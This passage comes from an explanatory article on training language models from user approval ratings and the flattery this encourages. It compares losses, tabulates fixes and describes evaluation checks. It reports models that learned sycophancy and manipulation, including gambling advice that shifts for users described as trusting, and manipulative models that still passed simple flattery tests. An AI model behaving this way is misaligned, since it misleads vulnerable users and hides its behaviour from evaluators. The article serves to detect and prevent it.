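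Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

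### What a better loss can fix

Suppose that 70 per cent of users approve of a flattering answer and 55 per cent approve of an accurate one. If users click the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, the recorded approval rates are 62 and 53 per cent. A loss that is robust to random errors will recover the original order, and so favour the flattering answer. Balancing the classes doesn't help either. If both answers have the same number of labels, balancing sets KTO's threshold at their average approval rate, so the flattering answer becomes more likely and the accurate one less likely.

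If users compared the two answers directly, IPO would move the policy less far towards the flattering one than DPO would at the same $\beta$. But IPO would still move the policy in the wrong direction, and it limits what the model learns from good labels as much as from bad ones.

| Problem | What can help |
|---|---|
| Users click the wrong button at random | More labels, or a loss that tolerates random errors |
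| One class is much larger than the other | Class weights |
| Approval rates differ between topics | Reweighting by prompt |
| The model memorises individual labels | Fewer epochs, or a bounded loss if there are pairs |
| Only certain users rate | Asking a random sample of users to rate |
| Users approve of flattery or bad advice | Expert ratings, or asking the same users again later |
| Users can't see the error | Logs, automatic checks, or experts who can see what happened |

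The loss or its weights can help with the first four problems. The last three require different labels.

### Checks for a run trained on user labels

A simple test for flattery is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. One benchmark that Williams and colleagues used adds a phrase such as "I think the answer is", followed by a right or wrong answer, to a quiz question and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. Their manipulative models often did no worse on such tests, so it also helps to take prompts from the training data and change only the details about the user. Gambling advice that changes when the notes describe the user as trusting is a sign of a problem.

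Several experts should rate each response, without seeing the users' ratings, on conversations kept out of training. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' preferences, its accuracy rose from 67 to 71 per cent on pairs where three annotators agreed, but stayed at 59 per cent on pairs with one randomly chosen label each. Testing only on single labels would have missed a real improvement.

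Results also need to be split by topic and user group. If approval among 2 per cent of users rises from 50 to 95 per cent because the model has started telling them what they want to hear, overall approval rises by only 0.9 points, which looks like a small success. An unusually large rise in one group is therefore as good a reason to read that group's conversations as a fall is. In Han and colleagues' live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

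Finally, developers can limit the weight of user labels. In KTO, the easiest way is to use a random sample of them. With 9,000 expert labels and 90,000 user labels, sampling 1,000 of the user labels keeps their share at 10 per cent. Nie and colleagues also watch for reward models that score a new version higher too often. In their worst release, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version higher 71 per cent of the time, while the one trained on internal traffic did so only 44 per cent of the time. One measure of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent in that release. They now aim to keep such win rates below 65 per cent.

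A limit on the total weight works best against habits that appear everywhere, such as saying goodbye too often. It gives less protection on topics where users supply nearly all the labels, as the experiment with 75 per cent safety data suggests. The limit should therefore apply within each topic, and sensitive topics without expert labels are better left out of training on user approval.
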